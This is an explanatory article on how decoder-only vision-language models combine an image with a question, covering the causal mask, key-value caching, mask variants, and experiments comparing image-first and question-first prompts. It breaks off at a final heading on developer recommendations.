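# Where question-conditioned perception happens in decoder-only vision-language models

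## How a vision-language model turns an image and a question into an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text in reply. Such models describe photographs, extract fields from scanned forms and operate software from screenshots. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides them into three parts: a network that turns the image into vectors, a language model that is mainly responsible for producing the answer, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the vectors. Most current models are decoder-only, which means they place image and text in a single sequence where each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Question-conditioned perception means any arrangement in which the question changes how a system processes the image. In a decoder-only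 model, the order of the sequence largely determines where that can happen.

*Finite Interaction Lens* (Fujisawa, 2026) showed a model images of four labeled, colored panels on a gray checkerboard and asked for the color of one panel. Given the same image, a competent model will answer a question about panel A and a question about panel B differently, perhaps with "red" and "blue". The pixels are the same both times, so the two computations diverge somewhere between the pixels and the answer. Finding where requires following the image through the model.

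### From pixels to image tokens

The image first goes to the vision encoder, usually a vision transformer. The encoder divides the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates the vectors through a stack of layers in which each vector can incorporate information from all the others. The result is a grid of feature vectors, each tied to a region of the image but also containing information about its surroundings.

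The size of the grid follows from simple arithmetic, which Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, set out for PLM, a model from Meta. Its encoder takes a square tile of 448 by 448 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The model then merges each 2 × 2 block of neighboring patches into one vector, so 256 remain. In general, a tile of height $H$ and width $W$, with patches of width $P$ and merging by a factor $D$ in each direction, yields

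$$N = \frac{HW}{D^2P^2}$$

vectors. PLM splits larger images into as many as 36 tiles, or 9,216 vectors, and encodes each tile on its own, so patches in different tiles cannot exchange information at this stage.

Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, uses 16-pixel patches and the same merging, so each vector covers 32 by 32 pixels and a 448 by 448 image becomes 196 vectors. An 896 by 896 image becomes 784 vectors, compared with 1,024 in the older Qwen2.5-VL, according to *VTCBench* (2025). The newer Qwen3.8 also uses one vector per 32 by 32 pixels, according to *ResVision* (2026). LLaVA 1.5, an earlier open model used in much interpretability research, doesn't merge patches and passes on all 576.

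In nearly all of these systems the encoder receives no text, partly for historical reasons. Developers typically train the encoder first, together with a separate text network, on very large collections of captioned images, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. They then discard the text network and attach the encoder to a language model. Further training on questions and answers often adjusts the encoder's weights. But when someone uses the finished model, the encoder receives only the pixels, so it computes the same grid for panel A as for panel B.

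A connector, commonly a small two-layer network, then converts the encoder's vectors to the width the language model accepts. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the model Fujisawa studied, that width is 2,560 numbers per vector. The converted vectors are called image tokens. Unlike text tokens, which stand for words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, image tokens are not restricted to a fixed set of vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) notes that decoding the connector's output into vocabulary words gives nothing meaningful.

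Qwen3-VL also injects features from three intermediate blocks of the image encoder into the first three layers of the language model, as *CAR* (2026) describes. These features add detail about the image but no information about the question, because the encoder processes the image without any text.

### The sequence and the causal mask

The model now places all the tokens in one sequence. *LearnPrunerV2* (2026) gives the usual layout as $X = [X_{sys}, X_{vis}, X_{text}]$, where a system prompt with general instructions comes first, then the image tokens, then the user's text. This is image-first order. The architecture also works with the question before the image (question-first order), but most developers recommend image-first. In Fujisawa's prompts, the image takes up 196 of the 218 positions (4 to 199), and the question follows. The imbalance is much greater with an image of ordinary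 size, which often needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, while a question needs perhaps a dozen or two.

The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-VL-8B). It keeps a vector, called the hidden state, at every position, and each layer adds two terms to that vector. A feed-forward network adds a term computed from that position alone. Attention adds a term computed from other positions, and it is the only way information moves between positions.

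To compute attention, a layer derives three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position, multiplied with the key at another, gives a score for how much the first should take from the second. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. Neo and colleagues write the whole operation as

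$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Every layer runs several such operations side by side, each with its own learned queries, keys and values; these are the attention heads.

The term $M$ is the causal mask. For position $i$ attending to position $j$, it is zero if $j$ is the same position or an earlier one, and minus infinity if $j$ comes later. A masked position gets a weight of exactly zero, so it contributes nothing, however relevant its content. For example, if a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three others, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score is replaced with minus infinity, its weight drops to zero and the other two rise to about 0.73 and 0.27.

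Language models have this mask because they learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, which would be pointless if a position could see later tokens. The vision encoder has no such restriction, but in the standard design the language model applies the mask to image tokens too. There, a token from the top of the picture can no longer draw on one from the bottom, and no image token can draw on a question that comes after it. As a result, the representations at image tokens in most current models "encode only information available from the image" (*Encoded but Unused*, 2026).

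The two computations therefore first differ at the panel label. The questions about panel A and panel B both begin "What color is panel", so the encoder's grid, the image tokens, the hidden states at all 196 image positions in every layer and the states at those shared words are identical in both runs.

### Prefill and the key-value cache

The model processes the image and question tokens together, even though the question comes later in the sequence. In a single pass known as prefill, it computes all positions of the prompt in parallel, one layer at a time. The hidden states at the image positions keep changing through all the layers, and only the causal mask prevents the question from influencing them.

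At the end of prefill the model takes the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt, the answer position, and converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the panels, most of the probability should fall on one color word. The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one, so that the probability of a whole reply $Y$ to an input $S$ is a product of single steps, as *RI-Prune* (2026) writes it:

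$$P(Y \mid S) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid S, y_{<i}).$$

Because of the mask, a new token cannot change anything at earlier positions. The model therefore stores the keys and values from prefill in a key-value cache and computes only the newest position at each step, instead of recomputing the entire prompt. The image tokens pass through the language model once, and their stored keys and values are reused for every word of the answer and every later turn of a conversation about the same picture.

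The cache also lets a system answer many questions about one image with less computation, by running prefill on the image once and continuing separately from there for each question. In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the alternative of putting all the questions in one prompt after the image. They point out that the added questions leave the image token representations unchanged. Earlier questions still helped the models answer later ones. Across 14 models, preventing the earlier questions from attending to the image lowered accuracy on the later ones by 1.77 percentage points on average. This help must come through the text, because later questions can attend to the tokens of earlier ones, which already carry information from the image.

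### Encoding and readout

There are thus two quite different ways for a question to make a difference. Write $h_i^{l}(I, q)$ for the hidden state at image position $i$ and layer $l$, given image $I$ and question $q$. Question-conditioned encoding means that these states themselves depend on the question, so that for some position and layer

$$h_i^{l}(I, q_A) \neq h_i^{l}(I, q_B).$$

In question-conditioned readout, the states at the image positions are the same at every layer whatever the question, and the question changes only what later positions take from them. The same distinction between changing the image representation and changing what is taken from it applies before the language model, to the grid of features and the connector's output.

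In the panel example with image-first order, the model can use only readout. The label "B" could help form a query that matches the keys at panel B's image tokens, so that the values from that region dominate the average. Alternatively, the text positions could collect the colors of all four panels, and a later layer could pick out the right one. Either way, the model holds a single description of the image and uses it differently depending on the question.

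*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which visual information reaches the answer position. In the direct pathway, the answer position reads it straight from the image tokens. In the text-mediated pathway, the question tokens read it first, and the answer position then reads it from them. Both pathways are possible even if the image tokens' states never change with the question.

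If the encoder blurs a small label while merging patches, later attention cannot restore it. A model that uses the question only during readout must therefore preserve enough detail to answer any question someone might ask. Question-conditioned encoding could in principle use the same number of tokens to represent the details relevant to the question. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so in practice and what the drawbacks are.

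Authors use these terms differently. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) also separates the steering of image representations from "read-out", but it uses "read-out" mainly to mean the answer position's access to the question. That access can fail even when the model's image representations are good.

### Where a question can enter

The question can affect image processing as early as the vision encoder. Thirukovalluru and colleagues built an encoder called TIE, in which the image patches attend to an embedded version of the question in every layer, so a question about panel A already produces a different grid from a question about panel B. The question can also enter at the connector, the module between the encoder and the language model. InstructBLIP (2023) supplies the instruction there, so the vectors that reach the language model depend on the request,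 although the encoder still works from pixels alone.

If the prompt puts the question before the image, the causal mask lets the image tokens attend to the question, so their states inside the language model can change with it from the first layer on. This requires only a different prompt, with no retraining. In the usual image-first order, the question enters at the text positions after the image, and it can affect perception only through what the text positions read from the image tokens.

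A prompt can repeat the image after the question, so that the tokens of the second copy can attend to the question and to all of the first copy. Abhinandan and colleagues tested such prompts. Some systems instead let the model request an enlarged crop while it is working on its answer. The encoder still processes the crop without the text, but the question has influenced which part of the image it receives, and the crop's tokens come after the question in the sequence.

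All of this concerns token insertion, which puts image tokens into the language model's input. The main alternative, cross-attention, keeps image features outside the text sequence, and text positions attend to them through dedicated layers.

### Three instruments for looking inside

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix, normally used only after the last layer, to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. This gives the vocabulary word that the state is closest to predicting. At an image position, that word may name what that part of the picture shows.

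Attention knockout blocks chosen attention links during a forward pass by adding minus infinity to their scores, as the causal mask does for later positions. For example, if accuracy falls when the answer position can no longer attend to the image tokens, the model needed those links for the task.

Causal patching, which many papers call activation patching, runs the model on two inputs and copies hidden states at chosen positions from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient. For example, both inputs might contain the same question about the color of panel A, which is red in the donor image and blue in the recipient image. If the patch changes the recipient's answer from blue to red, this shows that the copied states carried the information that decided the answer.

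Salazar and colleagues stress that knockout and patching can give different results, because knockout tests whether a model can work without a link, while patching tests what its ordinary computation relies on.

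## What the causal mask allows image tokens to know

When the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting any hidden state at an image position, whatever weights the model has learned. A short induction over the layers proves this, and its steps also show what a designer would have to change to let the question affect the image tokens.

### The proof

Number the positions from 1, and let $x_i$ be the vector that enters the language model at position $i$. In layer $l$, an attention head at position $i$ computes

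$$a_i^{l} = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \exp(r_{ij})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \exp(r_{ij})},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the score between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value at position $j$. The sums stop at $i$ because of the mask. The rest of the layer (additions, normalization and the feed-forward network) works on one position at a time, so that $h_i^{l+1} = F^{l}(h_i^{l}, a_i^{l})$ for some function $F^{l}$. The claim is that, at every layer, $h_i^{l}$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$.

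The claim holds before the first layer because $h_i^{0} = x_i$. Suppose it holds at layer $l$. The scores and values in the formula for $a_i^{l}$ come from hidden states at positions up to $i$, which by assumption depend only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$. The function $F^{l}$ adds no dependence on other positions. The claim therefore holds at layer $l+1$, and by induction at all layers.

If position $i$ belongs to the image, then $x_1, \dots, x_i$ consist of image tokens and any text before them. The encoder and connector produce the image tokens from pixels alone. Replacing or deleting a later question changes none of these vectors, so it cannot change $h_i^{l}$. It also doesn't change the extra image features that Qwen3-VL adds in its first layers.

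Image tokens also start out independent of the question in models with no vision encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model replaces the encoder with a single matrix multiplication, which converts each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into an input vector, and then adds the patch's coordinates.

The mask acts before the softmax, which prevents a later question from influencing the image tokens through the softmax's denominator. If a model instead set a masked token's weight to zero after the softmax, the token's score would still count in that denominator and affect the other weights.

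*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses the same result in the form of a derivative. For a final state at position $i$ and an intermediate state at a later position $p$,

$$\frac{\partial h_i^{L}}{\partial h_p^{l}} = 0 \quad \text{for } i < p.$$

The induction is slightly stronger than this, since it covers the replacement of the whole question as well as small changes to it.

### A small example

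For example, an image might have two tokens, the first with key (1, 0) and value 1, and the second with key (0, 1) and value 3. Question A has the query (2, 0) and question B has the query (0, 2). To keep the arithmetic simple, attention scores are unscaled dot products, and the question attends only to the image tokens.

Question A gives the two image tokens, whose values are 1 and 3, attention scores of 2 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the attention output is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.24. Question B reverses the weights, so its output is 2.76. The outputs differ even though the image tokens' keys and values are the same for both questions.

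Suppose also that each image token takes a plain average of the values at every position it may attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, so its new state is 1. The second averages 1 and 3, which gives 2. A second such layer would leave the first at 1 and move the second to 1.5. The image states change from layer to layer, but in the same way under both questions.

If the question comes first instead, with a value of 0 for question A and 5 for question B, the first image token averages two values, so its state is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 under A and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 under B. The second averages three values, so its state is (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33 under A and (5 + 1 + 3)/3 = 3 under B. Both image representations now depend on the question, which is the simplest form of question-conditioned encoding.

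### One image, many questions

The proof also covers cached keys and values, because they are functions of the hidden states. Reusing an image's cache for another question is therefore exact up to rounding. With a 1,024-token image and ten separate 20-token questions, a system that reuses the cache processes 1,224 prompt positions, compared with 10,440 for one that starts again for each question.

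The question then acts on the image only through the queries at text positions. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tests queries, keys and values separately in Qwen3-VL-8B by copying each from one run into another. Changing the query changes which tokens an attention head attends to, and changing the values changes the information it retrieves from them.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) took the reuse of cached images further. They condensed the model's internal representation of an image and its prompt into a context 20 times smaller, then asked several questions using only that context. The model kept 96% of its visual question answering performance. This suggests that much of what a typical question needs fits into far fewer vectors than the model normally stores, although the average can hide losses on the few questions that depend on a small detail.

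Rewording the question cannot recover such a detail once it is lost. Let $S(I)$ be everything the model stores at the image positions. In image-first order, the answer depends on the image only through $S(I)$, so if two images produce the same $S$, the model gives them the same answer probabilities for every question. In the toy example, suppose the connector merges the two tokens into their average, 2. The model then reads 2 for both questions, as it would for an image with values 0 and 4, so no question can distinguish the two images.

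Real images rarely produce exactly equal states, but the states can be close enough to make small print illegible. Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4, resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels and condenses it into 256 vectors, so each vector covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If the original is a page scanned at 3,584 pixels across, each vector covers a width of 224 original pixels. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed resolution can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. Google's remedy, Pan & Scan, cuts the whole image into crops, enlarges them and encodes each one. This gives the model more detail without using the question, but it uses more tokens.

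### System prompts and earlier turns

The proof shows only that text after the image cannot affect the image tokens. A system prompt normally comes before the image, and it can change the image states at every layer. Abhinandan and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL's states at the image positions in an ordinary image-first prompt with those for the image shown alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. They attribute the difference to the system prompt, since the mask prevents the question from affecting the image states.

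Image tokens can also attend to earlier turns of a conversation. If a user asks about one photograph and then uploads another, the second photograph's tokens can attend to the first question and its answer. Similarly, if a prompt gives several worked examples before the image of interest, that image's tokens can attend to the examples. When a developer writes "look for damaged packaging" in the system prompt, the order is effectively question-first, even if the user's own message starts with the image.

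*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tests placing the image tokens at the very start of the sequence, before any text, instead of in their usual place inside the user's message. A cached image would then remain valid under any system prompt, instead of going out of date whenever the system prompt changes.

Some layers also restrict how far back a position can attend. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers reach back only 1,024 tokens, so image tokens can attend directly to an instruction further back than that only in the remaining layers.

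### Masks that change the result

Causal attention suits pictures poorly because they have no left-to-right order, and several models relax it. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) defines the common alternatives. Under bidirectional masking, every position can attend to every other. Prefix masking applies this rule to the opening section of the sequence and keeps causal masking for the rest. If the question follows the image, image tokens can attend to it only when it falls inside the bidirectional section.

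Gemma 3 uses bidirectional attention only for image inputs, as Ji (2025) describes in *Gemma explained*. According to a comment in the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, tokens of the same image attend to one another in both directions, and attention is causal otherwise. A token from the top of a picture can thus draw on one from the bottom, but neither can draw on a later question. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) confirms this limit for Gemma 3. The induction still works if one treats the whole image as a single block, whose states depend on the complete image and any earlier text.

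PaliGemma, an earlier Google model with about three billion parameters, applies bidirectional attention to a prefix containing the image tokens followed by the prompt. Only the answer is causal. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *PaliGemma* that this lets image tokens "lookahead" at the task and update their representation. They chose the design to get the most out of a small model. Its training tasks included prompts such as "detect" followed by the name of an object, so the image tokens could attend to the name of the object to find, although the vision encoder received only pixels.

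The same weights can also run without letting image tokens attend to the text. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a comparison of vision-language models as the basis for robot control, puts PaliGemma's image tokens in the bidirectional prefix and the instruction in the causal part. The image states are then the same for every instruction. Whether image tokens depend on the request is therefore a matter of where the text is placed as well as which model is used. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) describes the opposite change, in a robot model built on Qwen3-VL that applies bidirectional attention to camera images and instruction together.

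Encoder-decoder models reach a similar result by processing the input in one stack of layers, the encoder, and generating the answer in another, the decoder. This encoder is part of the language model and comes after the vision encoder. In T5Gemma 2, which Google adapted from Gemma 3, image tokens always enter the encoder, where all tokens can attend to one another (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025). If the question enters the encoder too, the image states can depend on it. The model got limited training in this during pretraining, however, because image tokens shared the encoder only with text that came before the last image. The text after that image became the decoder's target.

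*Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests three finer-grained variants of the causal mask on models trained with the ordinary one. The first lets image tokens attend to later image tokens, the second to later text, and the third to both. Only the two that include later text can make the image states depend on the question.

For the toy example, the table gives each image token's state after one layer of plain averaging, under question A and then under question B.

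| Order and mask | First image token (A / B) | Second image token (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Image first, causal | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Image first, bidirectional within the image (Gemma 3) | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Image first, full attention over image and question (PaliGemma, T5Gemma 2) | 1.33 / 3 | 1.33 / 3 |
| Question first, causal | 0.5 / 3 | 1.33 / 3 |

With full attention, a new question changes the image states, so the language model has to process the image again and can reuse only the vision encoder's output. Reuse of cached states is still possible within a single answer. *LaViDa* (2025) is a vision-language model that fills in many answer tokens in parallel and revises the answer in steps. Its image and prompt tokens attend to each other but not to the answer, so the model can store their keys and values while the answer changes.

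Giving image tokens access to the question does not guarantee better answers. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) reports higher accuracy when the image comes before the question.

### Training bias and selective readout

The questions in the training data can strongly influence how a model represents an image, even though the causal mask prevents that representation from depending on the current question. The mask blocks information from later positions during a forward pass, but during training, gradients from errors in the answers flow back through attention to the image positions and adjust the weights used there. A model trained mostly on charts may therefore learn to represent axis labels precisely and background texture poorly, whatever the user asks.

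Gu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on individual tasks together with a small gate that selects which image tokens to delete. The gate selected well on most tasks without access to the question. They conclude that the gate does not need question-conditioned states. It could rely on properties of the image states that are useful for the task in general.

A fixed representation also doesn't force the model to use all of the image equally. In the toy example, question A puts 88% of its weight on one token, and a larger query would push that closer to 100%. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how selective the readout is in LLaVA 1.5. They ranked image tokens by the strength of their attention links with text, then blocked those links for some of the tokens while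 leaving attention among image tokens intact. Accuracy stayed stable when they blocked the links of the weakest-linked 90%, but blocking those of the strongest-linked 10% cut accuracy by more than half on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs. They take this to mean that only a subset of image tokens matters much for the output. However, the remaining tokens could still attend to the ones cut off from text, so they may have passed on some of the missing content.

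## Experiments that swap the order of image and question

The effect of order can be tested on an existing model by rearranging the prompt. In most published comparisons, models answer worse when the question comes before the image, often by more than ten percentage points. This order might be expected to help, because the image tokens can then attend to the question. If the question names panel B, for instance, the image tokens could record that panel's color precisely and neglect the other three panels.

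### Three models on three benchmarks

In July 2026, Gupta and Gandelsman gave three open models the same multiple-choice questions in both orders, using each model's standard chat format. Their question-first prompts also put the answer options before the image. The benchmarks were MMStar (1,500 questions selected to require the image), RealWorldQA (765 questions about real-world scenes) and AI2D (3,088 questions about science diagrams). The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column is question-first accuracy after extra training, described below.

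| Model | Benchmark | Image-first | Question-first | Gap | Question-first after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | MMStar | 61.6 | 35.5 | 26.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | RealWorldQA | 61.8 | 38.2 | 23.6 | 60.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | AI2D | 83.6 | 64.5 | 19.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 62.1 | 45.3 | 16.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RealWorldQA | 67.8 | 60.0 | 7.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AI2D | 84.5 | 69.3 | 15.2 | 82.3 |
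| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 63.9 | 44.9 | 19.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RealWorldQA | 71.6 | 65.5 | 6.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AI2D | 88.0 | 78.5 | 9.5 | 87.0 |

Image-first order scores higher in all nine comparisons. InternVL2-8B scores 29.2% on MMStar without the image. Adding the image raises that score by 32.4 points in image-first order but only 6.3 in question-first order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 26.6% without the image, and adding it raises the score by 35.5 points in image-first order and 18.7 in question-first order.

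Gupta and Gandelsman link the size of the gap to how much a benchmark depends on the image. AI2D depends on it less, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 59.3% of the questions correctly without seeing the diagram. But the relationship doesn't always hold, because both Qwen models lose more on AI2D than on RealWorldQA.

The gap nearly disappears in captioning. InternVL2-8B wrote one-sentence captions for 500 photographs. In image-first order, 6.8% of the captions mentioned an object that was not in the photograph, compared with 7.2% in question-first order, a difference of two captions. A request for a caption doesn't single out a detail or offer answer options, so it gives the model little information to use while processing the image.

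The gap also shrinks when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.8% and 62.6% on MMStar with the two orders, a gap of 7.2 points instead of 19.0. On RealWorldQA the gap shrank only from 6.1 points to 5.0. Written reasoning comes after both the image and the question, so the model can restate the question and then read the image again with the restated question in view. However, the reasoning version also has different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of written reasoning.

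### Training the weaker order to match the stronger

Gupta and Gandelsman tried to close the gap with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the very example it is about to answer. The model first processes the example in both orders, which produces two probability distributions over the answer options, $p_{IF}$ for image-first and $p_{QF}$ for question-first. The method holds the image-first distribution fixed as a target and measures how far the other is from it:

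$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{a} p_{IF}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{IF}(a)}{p_{QF}(a)}.$$

If the image-first run gives options A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the question-first run gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is about 0.53. It is zero when the two distributions match. Each gradient step changes the weights in a block of language-model layers to reduce the loss, without using the correct answer or changing the vision encoder. Before each further step, the model recomputes the image-first target with the new weights. InternVL2-8B takes five steps in total, Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes four and Qwen3-VL-8B takes three. After scoring the adapted model in both orders, the researchers restore the original weights and move on to the next example.

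Question-first accuracy rose by 4.1 to about 26 points across all nine settings. Image-first accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points in seven settings and did not change in the other two.

These gains are weaker evidence about question-first perception than their size suggests. The training target is the model's own image-first answer to the same question, so the question-first run can approach image-first accuracy by copying that answer. A cruder variant, which trains only on the option the image-first run ranks highest, reached 60.9% for InternVL2-8B on MMStar, close to the full method's 61.5%.

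Copying cannot explain all of the improvement, because the same model reached only 43.9% in the same number of steps when the researchers computed the target once and never updated it. They suggest that each update also sharpens the image-first prediction, which becomes a stronger target for the next step. This would fit the small gains in image-first accuracy, which copying could not produce. A symmetric version, which pulls each order toward the other, reached 45.3% and slightly lowered image-first accuracy.

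### Do the middle layers cause the gap?

To find where question-first processing goes wrong, Gupta and Gandelsman used causal patching. They copied the hidden state at the last prompt position from the image-first run into the question-first run, one layer at a time, and let the remaining layers run normally. They tested this on the questions that InternVL2-8B had answered correctly only in image-first order (487 in MMStar, 250 in RealWorldQA and 700 in AI2D). Patches before layer 17 corrected few of these answers, but the share corrected rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then leveled off. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar pattern on MMStar. Gupta and Gandelsman conclude that the failure is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers.

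The sharp rise in the patching results could also reflect when the decisive information reaches the last position in the image-first run. In an early layer, that position holds little information about the answer, so copying its state into the question-first run can do little to correct the output. In a late layer, the state largely determines the answer, so copying it transfers the answer too. The curve would look the same even if the question-first run had gone wrong much earlier, for example at the image tokens.

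The training results further weaken the case for a narrow location. Gupta and Gandelsman repeated the test-time training on six blocks of five layers in InternVL2-8B, from layers 5–9 to layers 20–24. Training any one of these blocks recovered more than 25 points on MMStar. Accuracy ranged from 60.7% to 61.7%, a difference of about 15 questions out of 1,500, with layers 16–20 the highest. On AI2D, training the first five layers raised accuracy from 64.5% to 82.0%, compared with 83.0% for layers 18–22. A change in early layers can compensate for a fault in later ones, so these results don't rule out a fault in the middle, but they give no reason to prefer that location either.

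### Moving the image through the text

Gan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested positions between the two extremes. For a text of length $L$, they inserted the image after a fraction $r$ of the text:

$$z(r) = [x_1, \dots, x_{\lfloor rL \rfloor},\; v,\; x_{\lfloor rL \rfloor + 1}, \dots, x_L],$$

where $v$ stands for the image tokens. Image-first order is $r = 0$ and question-first order is $r = 1$. They moved $r$ from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, keeping the text, image and generation settings the same, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and for the open models InternVL2-2B and Idefics2.

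Accuracy follows a U-shaped curve. It is highest with the image at the start, falls when the image interrupts the text, and partly recovers with the image at the end ($r = 1$). If the only problem were that text before the image is hard to use, accuracy should keep falling as more text moves there. Gan and colleagues attribute the recovery to the image's closeness to the answer. A simpler possible cause is that an image inserted at a fixed fraction of the text can split a sentence or separate a question from its options, whereas an image at the end leaves the text intact.

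The size of the drop in the middle is uncertain. The paper's table for images at the halfway point lists baseline accuracies identical to those for question-first order on every benchmark, so only the plotted curves support a difference between the two positions. The results at the two ends are clearer:

| Benchmark | 3B, image-first | 3B, question-first | 7B, image-first | 7B, question-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
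| MMStar | 56.4 | 41.0 | 62.4 | 45.8 |
| MMBench | 77.7 | 64.9 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| MuirBench | 36.9 | 40.4 | 45.4 | 45.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 58.6 | 51.6 | 69.0 | 61.7 |
| VLMs-are-Blind | 32.4 | 20.4 | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| ScienceQA-IMG | 80.1 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 75.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.3 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 31.8 |
| AI2D | 78.7 | 64.2 | 82.8 | 65.2 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMStar, these figures are within half a point of Gupta and Gandelsman's in both orders, so a quirk of one team's setup is unlikely to explain the gap.

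Idefics2's score fell from 75.1% to 29.5% on MMBench and from 30.2% to 17.3% on MMStar when the prompt ended with the image. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMStar, so poor perception alone cannot explain the second result. The model may often have failed to name a valid option.

Gan and colleagues also propose a remedy, dual-order contrastive decoding, which requires no training. The model processes both orders in parallel. At each step, the method takes the 16 next tokens that the question-first run considers most likely and scores each candidate $t$ by

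$$\text{score}(t) = (1-\beta)\,\log p_{QF}(t) + \beta\,\log p_{IF}(t),$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. The highest-scoring token joins both sequences. Suppose the question-first run gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, while the image-first run gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so "blue" wins.

This brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 62.6% on MMStar, matching its score with image-first order. As with test-time training, much of the gain comes from using the image-first answer. In the experiments with the image halfway through the text, the reported setting was $\beta = 1$, which removes the question-first term from the score. The method then returns the image-first choice unless that token is not among the candidates.

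Combining the predictions from both orders sometimes works better than using either order alone. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions, the 7B model scored 37.8% with the combined predictions, 35.8% with the image first and 31.8% with the question first. The question-first run may therefore add useful information, although averaging two imperfect predictions often helps whatever their source.

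### Earlier tests and cases where question-first order wins

Wardle and Susnjak (2024), in *Image First or Text First?*, tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. On 2,318 reasoning questions with one image each, putting the image before the question raised scores by about 5 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1 point for Claude 3 Haiku. On 795 school exam questions, some with several images, order made no statistically significant difference.

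In their most informative experiment, they took 363 algebra questions whose images contained only text or formulas, replaced each image with a transcription, and swapped the order again. GPT-4o had scored 55% with the image first and 45% with the question first. With transcriptions, it scored 64% and 35%. The order effect can therefore be even larger without images, which suggests that part of the penalty for putting the question first applies to language models in general.

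Some of the order effect also comes from the way a question refers to its options. In one set of chemistry questions, the image contained its own lettered options, and the text listed choices such as "Option B in the image" under different letters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 32% when the image moved to the end. The model often interpreted the image correctly but answered with the letter printed in the image instead of the one in the text.

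The clearest evidence for putting the question first comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 94% on 205 grammar questions in that order and 79% with the image first. The images contained the sentences to choose from, so question-first order put the question before its options, as in an exam paper. Question-first order still scored higher when transcriptions replaced the images, by 92% to 85%, so the advantage does not show that the question improved the model's vision. Claude 3 Haiku also did better with the question first on one type of physics question, scoring 48% against 18%. That result is harder to interpret because some large differences would arise by chance among the 92 question types in the data.

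In the newer experiments, question-first order beat image-first order only for the 3B model on MuirBench, a test of reasoning over several images, where the advantage was 3.5 points. The 7B model showed no such advantage. The developer Suresh R compared the two orders on 89 text-reading tasks with Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B. Both models did better overall with the image first, but full-page transcription went slightly better with the instruction first. The sample contained only a few such pages. Abhinandan and colleagues found no gap between the orders in the larger Gemma-3-27B, so putting the question first does not always hurt performance.

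Other studies of order sensitivity do not swap the order of the question and the images. In *Order Matters*, for example, Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024) moved the correct choice among four options and found that models did best when that choice came first or last, a pattern that resembles the U-shaped curve.

### What developers recommend

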